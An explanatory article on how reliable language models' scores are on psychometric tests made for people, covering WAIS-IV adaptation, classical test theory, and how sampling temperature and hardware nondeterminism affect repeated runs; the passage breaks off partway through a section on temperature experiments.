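# How reliable are language models' scores on psychometric tests made for people?

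## How a language model takes a test made for people

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, mostly with standardized tests. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of giving such tests to machines to a 1964 program that could solve parts of an intelligence test. The practice became common only with large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write an answer to almost any written question. Researchers now give these models IQ tests, vocabulary tests, creativity tests and personality questionnaires, and they often report the result on the human scale, as an IQ or a percentile. How much such a score means depends partly on whether the model would get the same score if it took the test again.

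The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, fourth edition (WAIS-IV), which psychologists give to adults one at a time, has fifteen subtests. One of them, Similarities, has questions like "How are a kite and an airplane alike?" In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) put questions of this kind to ten language models. Each prompt contained the manual's instructions, its worked example and the question, and the model wrote an answer. A clinical psychologist marked the answer by the manual's rules, which for Similarities allow zero, one or two points. A table then converted the total points into a score that shows how the model compares with people. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 15 on a scale where the average person scores 10, which is as high as or higher than about 95% of people in their late twenties.

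### Items, norms and the IQ scale

An *item* is one question on a test. According to *Assessing Cognitive Abilities Using the WAIS-IV* (Abdelhamid, Bassiouni and Gómez-Benito, 2021), Similarities has 18 items, Vocabulary has 30, and Information, a general-knowledge quiz, has 26. Some subtests, such as Similarities, give partial credit, while others, such as Information and Arithmetic, mark every answer right or wrong. The raw score is the sum of the points.

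A raw score means little until it is compared with other people's scores. A test's *norms* are the tables used for this comparison. For the WAIS-IV, they come from 2,200 people in the United States aged 16 to 90, and each age band has its own table. Norms matter for judging machines because people make mistakes too, including some that a researcher would not expect. Sartori and Orrù (2023), in *Language models and psychological sciences*, cite a finding that about 20% of people believe 400 is "more even" than 798. They complain that AI researchers rarely report the average human score on a task, and leave out the spread when they do. Both are needed to tell where a model stands relative to people.

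The plainest way to express a standing is the *percentile*: a score at the 95th percentile equals or beats the scores of about 95% of the comparison group. The IQ scale carries the same information in another form. By definition its average is 100 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. If z is the number of standard deviations by which someone beats the average, then

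IQ = 100 + 15 × z.

Test scores roughly follow a bell curve, so each IQ corresponds to a percentile. About 68% of people fall between 85 and 115. An IQ of 115 is at the 84th percentile, 130 at about the 98th and 145 at about the 99.9th. The percentiles are close together at the top, where there is also little data. In a group of 2,200, only about three people would be expected to score above 145.

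The WAIS-IV converts raw scores to this scale in two steps. First, the examiner uses the table for the person's age to convert each subtest's raw score into a scaled score, which runs from 1 to 19 with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Then the examiner adds the scaled scores of related subtests and looks up the sum in a second table, which gives an *index score* on the IQ scale. Index scores run from 50 to 150, according to *Comparing Intellectual and Memory Abilities of Older Autistic Adults*.

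GPT-4o scored 15 on Similarities, 16 on Vocabulary and 19 on Information. These scaled scores add up to 50, which corresponds to a Verbal Comprehension Index of 141 in the table. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a sum of 51 and an index of 143, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a sum of 52 and an index of 145. In this range, each additional scaled point raises the index by two points.

### Why one question can get two answers

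A language model produces its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Sartori and Orrù give the example of a sentence about a quick brown fox that stops after "the lazy". A model may give "dog" a probability of 99%, in which case nearly every draw produces "dog".

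Most test answers can vary more. Asked about the kite and the airplane, a model might usually answer "both fly", but sometimes "both have wings" or "both are made by people". Its opening words strongly affect which answer it gives, because the rest has to fit them. A psychologist following the manual may well give these answers different marks.

The same thing can happen to an item with a single right answer. If a model gets an item right in 80% of draws, two independent *runs*, each a complete administration of the test in a fresh session, will differ on that item 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 for right then wrong, plus the same for wrong then right), even though neither the model nor the question has changed. Over a whole test, some of these differences cancel out, but not necessarily all.

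A setting called the *temperature* controls how often less probable words appear. The researcher can also set the software to always choose the most probable word, which Ye and colleagues call greedy decoding. In principle, the same prompt then always produces the same text.

### Turning the WAIS-IV into prompts

The WAIS-IV groups its subtests under four indexes. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues could give the models most of the test, though in very different forms.

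| Index | Subtests given | How the models got them | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal Comprehension | Similarities, Vocabulary, Information, Comprehension | Text, all ten models | None |
| Working Memory | Digit Span, Arithmetic, Letter-Number Sequencing | Text, all ten models | None |
| Perceptual Reasoning | Matrix Reasoning, Visual Puzzles, Figure Weights, Picture Completion | Images with text, six models | Block Design |
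| Processing Speed | None | Not given | Symbol Search, Coding, Cancellation |

The verbal subtests needed the least change because they already consist of words. The perceptual subtests use pictures, so only the six models that accepted images could take them. In Matrix Reasoning, for instance, the test-taker picks the image that completes a pattern. The models couldn't take Block Design, which requires arranging real blocks by hand. The manual allows Figure Weights, a set of puzzles about balancing scales, as a substitute, so the researchers could still compute a perceptual index.

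The researchers had no such workaround for the speed subtests, in which a person works through rows of symbols against the clock. They saw no clear way to give these to a model while following the manual, and a full-scale IQ requires a Processing Speed index. Pearson's guidance for examiners who test people over a video link, *Telepractice and the WAIS-IV CDN*, likewise rules out a full-scale IQ for a person who has missed three of the ten core subtests, including all those of processing speed. The models also missed three: Block Design, Symbol Search and Coding. Any figure quoted from this study as a model's "IQ" is therefore its score on only one of the four indexes.

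Two clinical psychologists trained in the WAIS-IV scored the test. One marked each answer, and both reviewed the ambiguous ones and agreed on a mark. They used the norms for ages 25 to 29.

The 2024 study's scores are now out of date. Most of the models did extremely well on the verbal and memory indexes but scored close to the bottom of the scale on the perceptual index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81 was by far the best result. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much the same team, used new items in the style of the old ones. On 45 pattern puzzles, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 29% right and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80%. The 2024 study is still useful for its procedure, which shows unusually clearly how researchers adapt a test made for people so that a language model can take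 it.

### Which test conditions carry over

A test's norms apply to people who took it in a certain way. For the fluoride study *Early Childhood Exposures to Fluorides and Cognitive Neurodevelopment*, trained psychologists gave the WAIS-IV one-on-one in a quiet room, with the participant facing a plain wall. Pearson's *Telepractice and the WAIS-IV* notes that the norms come from in-person testing and treats even a video call as a deviation from the standard procedure, though a video call is much closer to that procedure than a text prompt is.

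The clearest loss is that the test is no longer spoken aloud. In Digit Span, an examiner reads out a string of digits, and the person has to repeat them from memory. A model has the digits in its prompt the whole time. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of access helped the models on some subtests. In the simplest version, repeating the digits in the same order, it arguably turns a memory test into a copying test. All ten models repeated nine digits, the subtest's maximum, which only 17.5% of people in their late twenties manage. The ten included Gemini Nano, a small model for phones, which could repeat no more than three digits in reverse order.

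The spoken wording also led to failures that are hard to attribute to memory. The researchers removed some phrases that made no sense in a prompt, such as the one about how often the examiner may repeat a problem, but they left in "Listen" and "Just say what I say". Some models replied that they could not hear, or wrote "Okay, I'm listening!" and stopped. The researchers gave no further instructions, so these models failed the item.

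The time limits were also removed. A person does the Arithmetic subtest against the clock and without pencil and paper, whereas a model can write out its working, and Ye and colleagues note that prompting a model to reason step by step can raise its performance on reasoning tasks. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* (Loconte, Orrù and colleagues, 2024), an Italian study, gave four models clinical tests of planning, inhibition and reasoning. One of its word puzzles gives people 15 seconds per item, but the researchers dropped the limit for the models and still compared their totals with the human norms. They also turned a planning test with beads on pegs into written descriptions of where the beads were.

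The core WAIS-IV subtests take a person about 60 to 90 minutes, long enough for tiredness and practice effects to build up. With a model, the researcher decides how much carries over from one item to the next. Nothing carries over if each item is given in a fresh session. If the items are all given in one conversation, the earlier questions and answers remain in the text from which the model computes its next word. These two setups are different tests in a way that has no real counterpart for people, and papers do not always make clear which one was used.

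Even the order of the items rests on human data. WAIS-IV subtests go from easy to hard, and an examiner normally stops after a set number of zeros in a row, assuming the person would fail the rest. This assumption is imperfect for people. In a sample of 250 Egyptian adults, Abdelhamid and colleagues found that item 19 of Arithmetic was easier than items 16, 17 and 18. There is less reason to trust the assumption for models. The 2026 paper's vocabulary test used more and more unusual words, but the models did about as well on the rare words as on the common ones.

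Finally, researchers have to assign the model an age and, for some tests, a sex or level of schooling. The WAIS-IV study treated its models as people in their late twenties. Loconte and colleagues chose the characteristics that carried the largest penalty under each test's scoring rules, to keep their conclusions conservative. They therefore treated the same model as 31 to 45 years old with more than 15 years of schooling for one test, 30 to 39 for another, and male for a third. This is a reasonable way to be cautious, but it makes the final percentile depend on a choice unrelated to the model's answers.

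### What can change between two administrations

In the 2024 results, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a verbal index of 143 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, has 136. This seems to conflict with the paper's summary that older models consistently did worse. The older model may have been better at these subtests, or a second run might have reversed the order. The paper reports no repeat runs or temperature setting, so readers can't tell.

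Some researchers now keep better records. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), every model gets the same standard instructions and the same items in their original order, and goes through the whole set several times in independent runs. The researchers store each raw answer with the model's identifier, the language, the item and the run number. With records like these one can ask what a score depends on. There are five main candidates:

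- Runs. The same model gets the same prompts in a fresh session, and the software draws different words.
- Temperature. A researcher who changes this setting changes how often the less probable answers appear.
- Wording. "Listen carefully to each word" could just as well be "Read each word". A *wording variant* is meant to ask the same thing in other words, in another order or in another layout.
- Items. The 18 questions in Similarities stand in for a vast number of possible ones, and another 18 would probably give a somewhat different total.
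- Elapsed time. Months later, the company may have changed the model behind the same name, or the test questions may have found their way into the text on which it trains its models.

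## What reliability means, and what a single model's true score is

Whichever of these five causes moves a score, psychologists describe the movement with the same piece of arithmetic, known as classical test theory. It starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E.

The observed score is what the test-taker got this time. The *true score* is the average the same test-taker would get by taking the test independently an endless number of times under stated conditions. The error is the observed score minus the true score. If a model's true score on a 100-item vocabulary test is 70, a run that gives 73 has an error of +3 and a run that gives 68 has an error of −2.

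Brennan (2021), in *Measurement Models*, calls the equation "deceptively simple" because nobody can observe either of the terms on the right. The errors average out to zero in the long run because the true score is defined as the average.

The theory becomes useful once there is a whole group of test-takers. Their observed scores differ partly because their true scores differ and partly because of error. The errors average zero for strong and weak test-takers alike, so they don't correlate with the true scores, and the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) simply add up:

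variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors.

The *reliability coefficient* is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores.

It runs from 0, where all the differences in the group are error, to 1, where none are. The *standard error of measurement* is the standard deviation of the errors, so it gives the typical distance between an observed score and the true score, in score points. Rearranging the two equations above gives

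standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability),

where SD is the standard deviation of the group's observed scores.

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly. The basic method is to measure everyone twice. If the errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, the two sets of scores have only the true scores in common, and the correlation between the two sets equals the reliability. Giving the same test again later yields *test-retest reliability*. Giving *parallel forms*, two tests with different items or wordings that measure the same ability equally well, yields parallel-forms reliability.

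Researchers who have given a test only once use *internal consistency*, the degree to which its items rank people similarly. The usual statistic, coefficient alpha, is roughly the average correlation between halves of the test across every possible split, corrected for each half being shorter than the full test. Because alpha comes from a single sitting, it doesn't measure whether scores would change at another one.

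### Reliability figures for people

Canivez (2010), in *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, reviewed the reliability evidence in the WAIS-IV's technical manual. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives figures for the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire that asks people to describe themselves and scores them on five broad traits. The standard errors in the table come from the formula above.

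| Score | Kind of reliability | Coefficient | SD of the scale | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAIS-IV Full Scale IQ | Internal consistency | 0.97–0.98 | 15 | 2.1–2.6 |
| WAIS-IV index scores | Internal consistency | 0.87–0.98 | 15 | 2.1–5.4 |
| WAIS-IV subtests | Internal consistency | 0.71–0.96 | 3 | 0.6–1.6 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 traits | Retest after eight weeks | 0.76–0.84 | 1 (in standard deviations) | 0.40–0.49 |

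About 95% of observed scores fall within two standard errors of the true score, which for a full-scale IQ means within 4 or 5 points. On the IQ scale, the personality traits would have a standard error of 6 to 7 points, compared with 2 to 2.5 for IQ. Part of the difference arises because the personality coefficients compare scores taken eight weeks apart, which leaves time for moods and circumstances to change, while the IQ coefficient comes from a single sitting.

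Canivez calls the WAIS-IV's standard errors best-case estimates because they leave out changes over time and mistakes in giving and marking the test. The publisher did retest 298 people, after an average of 22 days. The full-scale IQ and the verbal index were the most stable scores. People scored higher the second time, especially on the perceptual subtests, where practice seems to help most.

A retest correlation measures how well people keep their places relative to one another, so a gain that everyone shares equally does not affect it. If all 298 people had gained exactly five points, the correlation would have been 1, even though every score had changed.

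Marking also adds some error. When three psychology graduate students independently marked 60 people's answers to the four verbal subtests, their agreement coefficients ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. That is high, but these subtests are also the easiest to adapt for language models, so a little of this error would remain even if a model gave exactly the same answers again and a different person marked them.

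The published standard error of an IQ test describes how much people's scores vary, including from lapses of attention and patchy knowledge. It can't be assumed to apply to a model's score, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's verbal index of 143 or GPT-4 Turbo's 136. A model's errors could be larger or smaller, and the only way to find out is to measure them on models.

### Why a reliable score can still be wrong

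Reliability is whether a score repeats, and *validity* is whether it means what the researcher takes it to mean. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stops at its maximum every time. Its readings are perfectly consistent but useless for measuring the water's temperature.

A psychological test can also be reliable without measuring anything useful. In the book chapter *True scores*, Borsboom (2009) imagines a test that asks people whether they would like to be a military leader, gives them a sum to solve and asks whether they are over six feet tall. The tester adds up the answers and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. This test would probably be very reliable, because people differ a lot in height and in the length of their names, and neither changes over a few days. An equivalent for a language model might be a vocabulary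 test whose answers it has memorised. The model would get the same high score every time, but the score would be a poor measure of how well it handles words in general.

In the other direction the two are linked, because low reliability limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else. Random error makes the scores spread out more, but the extra spread has no connection with any other measure, so it only dilutes the correlation:

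observed correlation = correlation between true scores × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Even if the true scores correlate perfectly and the other measure has no error at all, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. Lin works this out for a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, where the ceiling is √0.40, or about 0.63. (Lin also repeats the old rule that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. As a statement about coefficients this isn't quite right, since 0.63 is more than 0.40.)

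Suppose researchers give some models a creativity test with this reliability and find that the scores correlate 0.30 with readers' ratings of the models' stories. If the ratings were free of error, the correlation between true scores could be 0.47, and it could be higher if they weren't. Without knowing the test's reliability, the researchers couldn't tell whether the weak correlation came from a test that has little to do with writing good stories or from a decent test with noisy scores.

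### The man whose memory is wiped

A true score is defined in terms of endless independent administrations of a test, which are impossible with a person because people remember their earlier answers and get bored. The idea came from astronomy, where astronomers can measure a distant planet's position again and again without affecting it, and the errors average out. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating essay marks in the same way, with the average judgement of competent examiners as the true mark.

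Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968) gave the theory its standard form, dealt with the problem with a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Mr Brown isn't sure what he thinks of the United Nations. An interviewer asks him whether he is in favour of it, wipes his memory and asks again, many times. His answers vary, and the proportion of yeses is his true score on this question.

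Real surveys can do a little of this repetition. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate* describes research in which people answered the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few unrelated questions in between. About 23% of the answers changed, though nothing in the world had changed in those few minutes. In a separate set of 9,472 respondents, nobody mentioned noticing a repeated question. Two answers per person are still far from endless repetition.

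A language model comes much closer. In a fresh session, it has no record of having seen the test before. It doesn't get tired or pick up tricks from one run to the next, because answering questions doesn't change its parameters, the numbers set during training. A researcher can repeat a test a thousand times and average the scores. For this to work, any feature that carries notes from one conversation to another has to be off, and the company must not replace the model partway through. A researcher who has a copy of the model's parameters can rule out a replacement.

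This also changes the force of Borsboom's criticism of the true score, which he wrote with people in mind. He complains, among other things, that the thought experiment never specifies what makes Mr Brown's answers differ between repetitions. If nothing about him or his surroundings changes, the randomness must be inherent in him, like the randomness in quantum physics. If everything may change, he also has to answer under water and during a game of tennis. If only some things change, somebody has to choose them, and "random error" is then just a name for whatever that person chose.

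A language model's answers can vary under identical conditions because the software draws words at random. Researchers still have to choose which conditions to hold constant when they define the model's true score, but this is an ordinary decision about study design. They can define the true score for one exact prompt at one temperature, or for all reasonable wordings of the prompt, and the same model can have a different value under each definition. The term "the model's true score" is therefore incomplete without a list of what stays fixed and what varies.

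Borsboom also objects that a person would need infinitely many true scores, one for every possible test. He prefers to treat the true score as a disposition, like the fragility of a vase. Dropping a vase shows whether it is fragile, but Mr Brown's disposition concerns a situation that can never happen. A language model is more like the vase, because a researcher can create the situation and observe the result. Models therefore fit classical test theory reasonably well, and better than people do.

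None of this answers what Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, considers the most important objection, that the theory leaves out the attribute the test is supposed to measure. The equation contains a score, an average score and an error, but no term for intelligence or vocabulary. His example is a diagnostic test that detects Alzheimer's disease in 80% of the patients who have it. If a positive result is coded as 1 and a negative one as 0, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.8, although that number does not describe how much Alzheimer's the patient has. In the same way, a thousand runs can estimate a model's average on the Similarities subtest to within a fraction of a point without showing whether that average reflects verbal reasoning.

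### The same precision, a different coefficient

Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that comes from differences in true scores, so it depends on which models take the test. Suppose a test's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points for every model. One researcher gives the test to a broad mix of models, from tiny ones to the best available, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20. The reliability is 400 / (400 + 9), or 0.98. Another researcher gives it only to the leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 4. The reliability is then 16 / (16 + 9), or 0.64.

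By the usual standards for human tests, the first figure is excellent and the second is mediocre. Yet a model that belongs to both groups has the same true score in each, and its measured score is typically off by the same 3 points. The figures differ because an error of that size barely affects the comparison between a tiny model and a leading one, but makes it hard to tell two leading models apart.

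In the extreme case of a group of one model, the true score doesn't vary, so the top of the fraction is zero and so is the reliability, however precise the test is. Saying that "the reliability of GPT-4o's score is 0.9" therefore makes no sense without specifying which group of test-takers the coefficient describes. For a single model, the relevant figure is the standard error.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) shows the effect in published results for 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Half of the models had no more than about 7 billion parameters, which is small. The results covered 12 tests, on subjects including school mathematics, history and common-sense reasoning. Most were benchmarks that AI researchers had built for machines, but Ilić and Gignac sorted them into the categories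 psychologists use for human abilities and analysed them as psychologists analyse an intelligence test.

The 12 tests had a median internal consistency of 0.97. Ilić and Gignac cite an average of 0.88 for the WAIS-IV's subtests, according to its manual, and think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. They suggest that models are more reliable test-takers because they don't have the emotional and physical ups and downs that people do. They also note that the tests were long, with a median of 300 items.

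The length surely contributed. The suggestion about ups and downs is harder to assess, because the study didn't run any model twice, and coefficient alpha would not detect a model that did better on Tuesday than on Monday. The spread of the models is a further explanation, and the formula for the standard error makes it visible. Two of the tests had almost the same number of items:

| Test | Items | SD across the 591 models | Internal consistency | Standard error |
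| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary Mathematics | 51 | 11.0 points | 0.74 | 5.6 points |
| High School US History | 48 | 31.5 points | 0.97 | 5.5 points |

The history test has a much higher reliability coefficient than the mathematics test, but the two tests have the same standard error, so they are equally precise. The coefficients differ because the models' scores varied much more in history, where some models got nearly everything right and others scored close to chance. If the spread in history had been as small as in mathematics, the same standard error would have produced a coefficient of about 0.75. If the test had been given only to leading models, whose true scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the coefficient would have been about 0.35.

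The researchers had also dropped some items that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. This is common when building tests for people, but it raises internal consistency.

The study's main finding was that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. As Ilić and Gignac note, high reliability explains some of this, because it raises the upper limit on the correlations. With only the six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63. A very mixed group of models also raises correlations, for the same reason that it raises reliability.

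So a coefficient of 0.97 is good evidence that a test can sort 591 assorted models into a sensible order, but weak evidence about how much one particular model's score would change if someone ran the test again. Measuring that change requires rerunning the test on that model.

### A model that never varies, and one that always does

Two hypothetical models show where the definitions work and where they don't. The first always picks the most probable word, and it scores 80 out of 100 on every run. When a researcher rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, it scores 72 on every run.

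If the stated conditions include the exact wording, this model has a true score of 80 with the original wording and 72 with the new one, and the standard error is zero in both cases. If the conditions allow either wording and weight them equally, the true score is the average, 76, and each result is off by 4 points. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who learns that the standard error is zero will probably assume, wrongly, that the score doesn't depend on how the instructions are worded.

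Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that retest consistency is nearly perfect at temperature 0, but that this may also be the setting least like the way people actually use the model. Lin therefore asks for evidence from retests, equivalent prompts and internal consistency before anyone describes a score as a property of the model. That seems right, since a model that gives identical answers on every retest could still score differently when the prompt is reworded.

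The other model solves every item half the time, as if it tossed a coin for each, so its true score on 100 items is 50. For an item with a probability p of a correct answer, the variance between runs is p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Here it is 0.25 per item, or 25 for all 100 items, so the standard deviation of the total score is 5 points. Most runs fall between 40 and 60. The total looks fairly steady, although any two runs disagree on about half of the items.

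A model that always solves the same 50 items and never solves the others also has a true score of 50, but its total never changes. The difference matters to someone who needs help with a particular problem, because asking again is worthwhile only with the coin-tossing model.

Suppose both models take a new test of 100 items from the same large pool, and the second model knows exactly half of that pool. The coin-tossing model's true score is still 50, because it has an even chance on every item. The consistent model's true score on the new test might be 46 or 55, depending on how many of the items it knows, and across many such tests its true scores would have a standard deviation of 5 points. If each model took every new test once, the coin-tosser's scores would vary just as widely. Its scores vary because it answers inconsistently, whereas the other model is perfectly consistent but the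 test is too short to estimate precisely how much of the pool it knows.

Rerunning the same test improves the estimate for the coin-tosser but not for the consistent model, while adding items improves it for both. More testing doesn't make the coin-tosser more consistent, though. With 10,000 items, its score would nearly always be between 49% and 51%, but it would still have a 50% chance of solving any given item.

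### The mean, the best and the worst of several runs

Researchers who run a test several times then have to decide which number to report. Ten runs of the same 100-item test would give these results on average:

| | Solves every item half the time | Always solves the same 50 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the ten totals | 50 | 50 |
| Best total | About 58 | 50 |
| Worst total | About 42 | 50 |
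| Items solved at least once | 99.9 | 50 |
| Items solved all ten times | 0.1 | 50 |

The mean across runs estimates the model's true score. Its standard error is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. The mean is also the right number to compare with human norms, because those norms come from people who took the test once, and the mean estimates what the model would typically score on a single run.

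A model's best score keeps rising with the number of runs, so it doesn't estimate anything fixed. The coin-tossing model's best total is about 58 in ten runs and about 62 in a hundred, though the model hasn't changed. Comparing the best score with human norms gives the model an advantage that the people in the norm sample didn't have. If a model's true score is an IQ of 130 and its runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, its best score in ten runs will be around 135.

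Picking the best answer to each item can give a much higher score than picking the best run. For the coin-tosser, the scores are 99.9 items and 58. The higher score is meaningful in practice when there is a quick and dependable way to recognise a right answer, such as a program that checks a proof, because a user can then ask ten times and keep the answer that works. Without such a check, the user can't tell which of the ten answers are right. Even with a check, the score needs careful interpretation on a multiple-choice test, because a model that guesses at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time.

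The lowest total likewise tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so an eleventh run may well score below the worst of the first ten. For someone who needs the model to get a given question right every time, the number of items it solved in all ten runs is more informative than its worst total. The coin-tosser solved almost no items in all ten, while the consistent model solved the same 50 each time.

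## Repeating the same test: sampling, temperature and hardware

The temperature determines how strongly the software's random draw favours the likeliest tokens. The model first computes a score for every token that could come next. The software divides each score by the temperature, T, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to that power, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a token with score z, this gives

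probability = e^(z/T) / the sum of e^(z/T) over all candidate tokens.

Mathematicians call this the softmax function. Suppose a multiple-choice item has three options, and the model gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so A has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 67%. At T = 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and A's probability rises to 87%. At T = 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the option with the highest score.

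| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of A | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| Probability of B | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| Probability of C | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Chance that two runs give different answers | 49% | 23% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but more accurate only on items where its most likely answer is right. In one example, where A is the most likely answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of choosing A from 67% to 87% and reduces the chance of choosing B from 24% to 12%. The change therefore improves accuracy if A is right and reduces it if B is right.

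These effects partly cancel out over a whole test. For example, two tests might each have 100 items, all with the same three scores as above. On the first test, the model's first choice is right on 50 items and its second choice is right on the other 50. On the second test, the split is 80 and 20.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, favourite right on 50 items | 45.5 | 49.2 | 50 |
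| Average score, favourite right on 80 items | 58.1 | 71.7 | 80 |
| Standard deviation between runs, either test | About 4.5 | About 3.3 | 0 |

The spread shrinks in the same way on both tests, but the average barely changes on the first and rises by 22 points on the second. The model therefore has a different true score at each temperature, and a researcher can't work out the difference from the formula alone. If the model gives one answer to an item a probability of 99%, neither the average nor the spread for that item changes much.

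### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Two runs at temperature 0 often differ, although according to the table they never should. The explanation starts with rounding, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and adding that to 1,000 would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions, and a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

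A common explanation for why the order changes between two identical requests is that the many processors on a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argued that this is mostly wrong. Its example was a large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. Repeating it 1,000 times on the same chip with the same numbers gives exactly the same result every time.

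The company's explanation is that a server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, and that the order of the additions depends on the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a model's answer to a vocabulary item can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *LLM-42* (2026) gives much the same account, and adds that the small differences spread through the model's layers and from one token to the next until they change the text.

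A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, because the most likely token stays the same. But it can change the output when two tokens are almost tied, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two texts were identical up to that word and different from there on.

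Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 in twelve hardware set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. With the 16-bit number format that many systems use, the set-up had the largest effect on a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. That is about as much variation as random sampling could have caused, since a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. With 32-bit numbers, which keep many more digits, the standard deviation was zero.

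The other three models varied less on the same problems, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.6 points. The two reasoning models varied more than the two that answer directly. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and their two most likely next tokens tend to be close in probability, so there are more chances for a near-tie to change the rest of the text.

Scores varied much less on a longer test of 500 mathematics problems. The first model's standard deviation was only about 1 point, although its text differed somewhere between runs on more than 90% of the problems. Yuan and colleagues also deliberately changed the hardware, so a researcher who reruns a test on one machine under a constant load may see less variation.

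*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts the probabilities themselves, so it may also affect results above temperature 0. Averaging over several runs seems to remove most of this effect. When Yuan and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and averaged 64 runs of the 30 problems, each model's average had a standard deviation of less than 1 point across set-ups. They recommend several runs at a temperature above 0 when resources allow, and 32-bit numbers for a single run at temperature 0.

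### What it takes to get identical output

Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this produced identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* proposes generating text in the usual way, checking it, and redoing any part that fails the check. A provider could then check only the requests that need identical output, and the others would run at nearly full speed.

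These methods have not yet eliminated the problem. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) describes the same prompt producing different text at temperature 0 depending on whether the software processes it alone or in a batch.

Above temperature 0, a researcher who wants identical output also has to control the random draw. Software usually does this with a *seed*, a starting number that makes a random number generator produce the same sequence each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the draw but not the rounding, so the researcher also needs calculations that don't depend on the batch. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), a study of repeated runs, found that most of the companies whose models it tested offered no seed setting. Even when a company offers one, it doesn't guarantee the same output after the company changes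 its infrastructure.

Identical output helps researchers check each other's results, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate of what the model can do. A model might score 60% on the 30 mathematics problems every time on one machine and 50% every time on another. As with the reworded instructions, a researcher using either machine would see a standard error of zero. Several runs at a moderate temperature would show that the score varies.

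### What changing the temperature did in practice

Potatmitis and colleagues tested whether a lower temperature reduces the spread of scores, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The average score barely changed and, more surprisingly, the spread didn't shrink. The middle half of the runs covered about as wide a range at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes a wider one.

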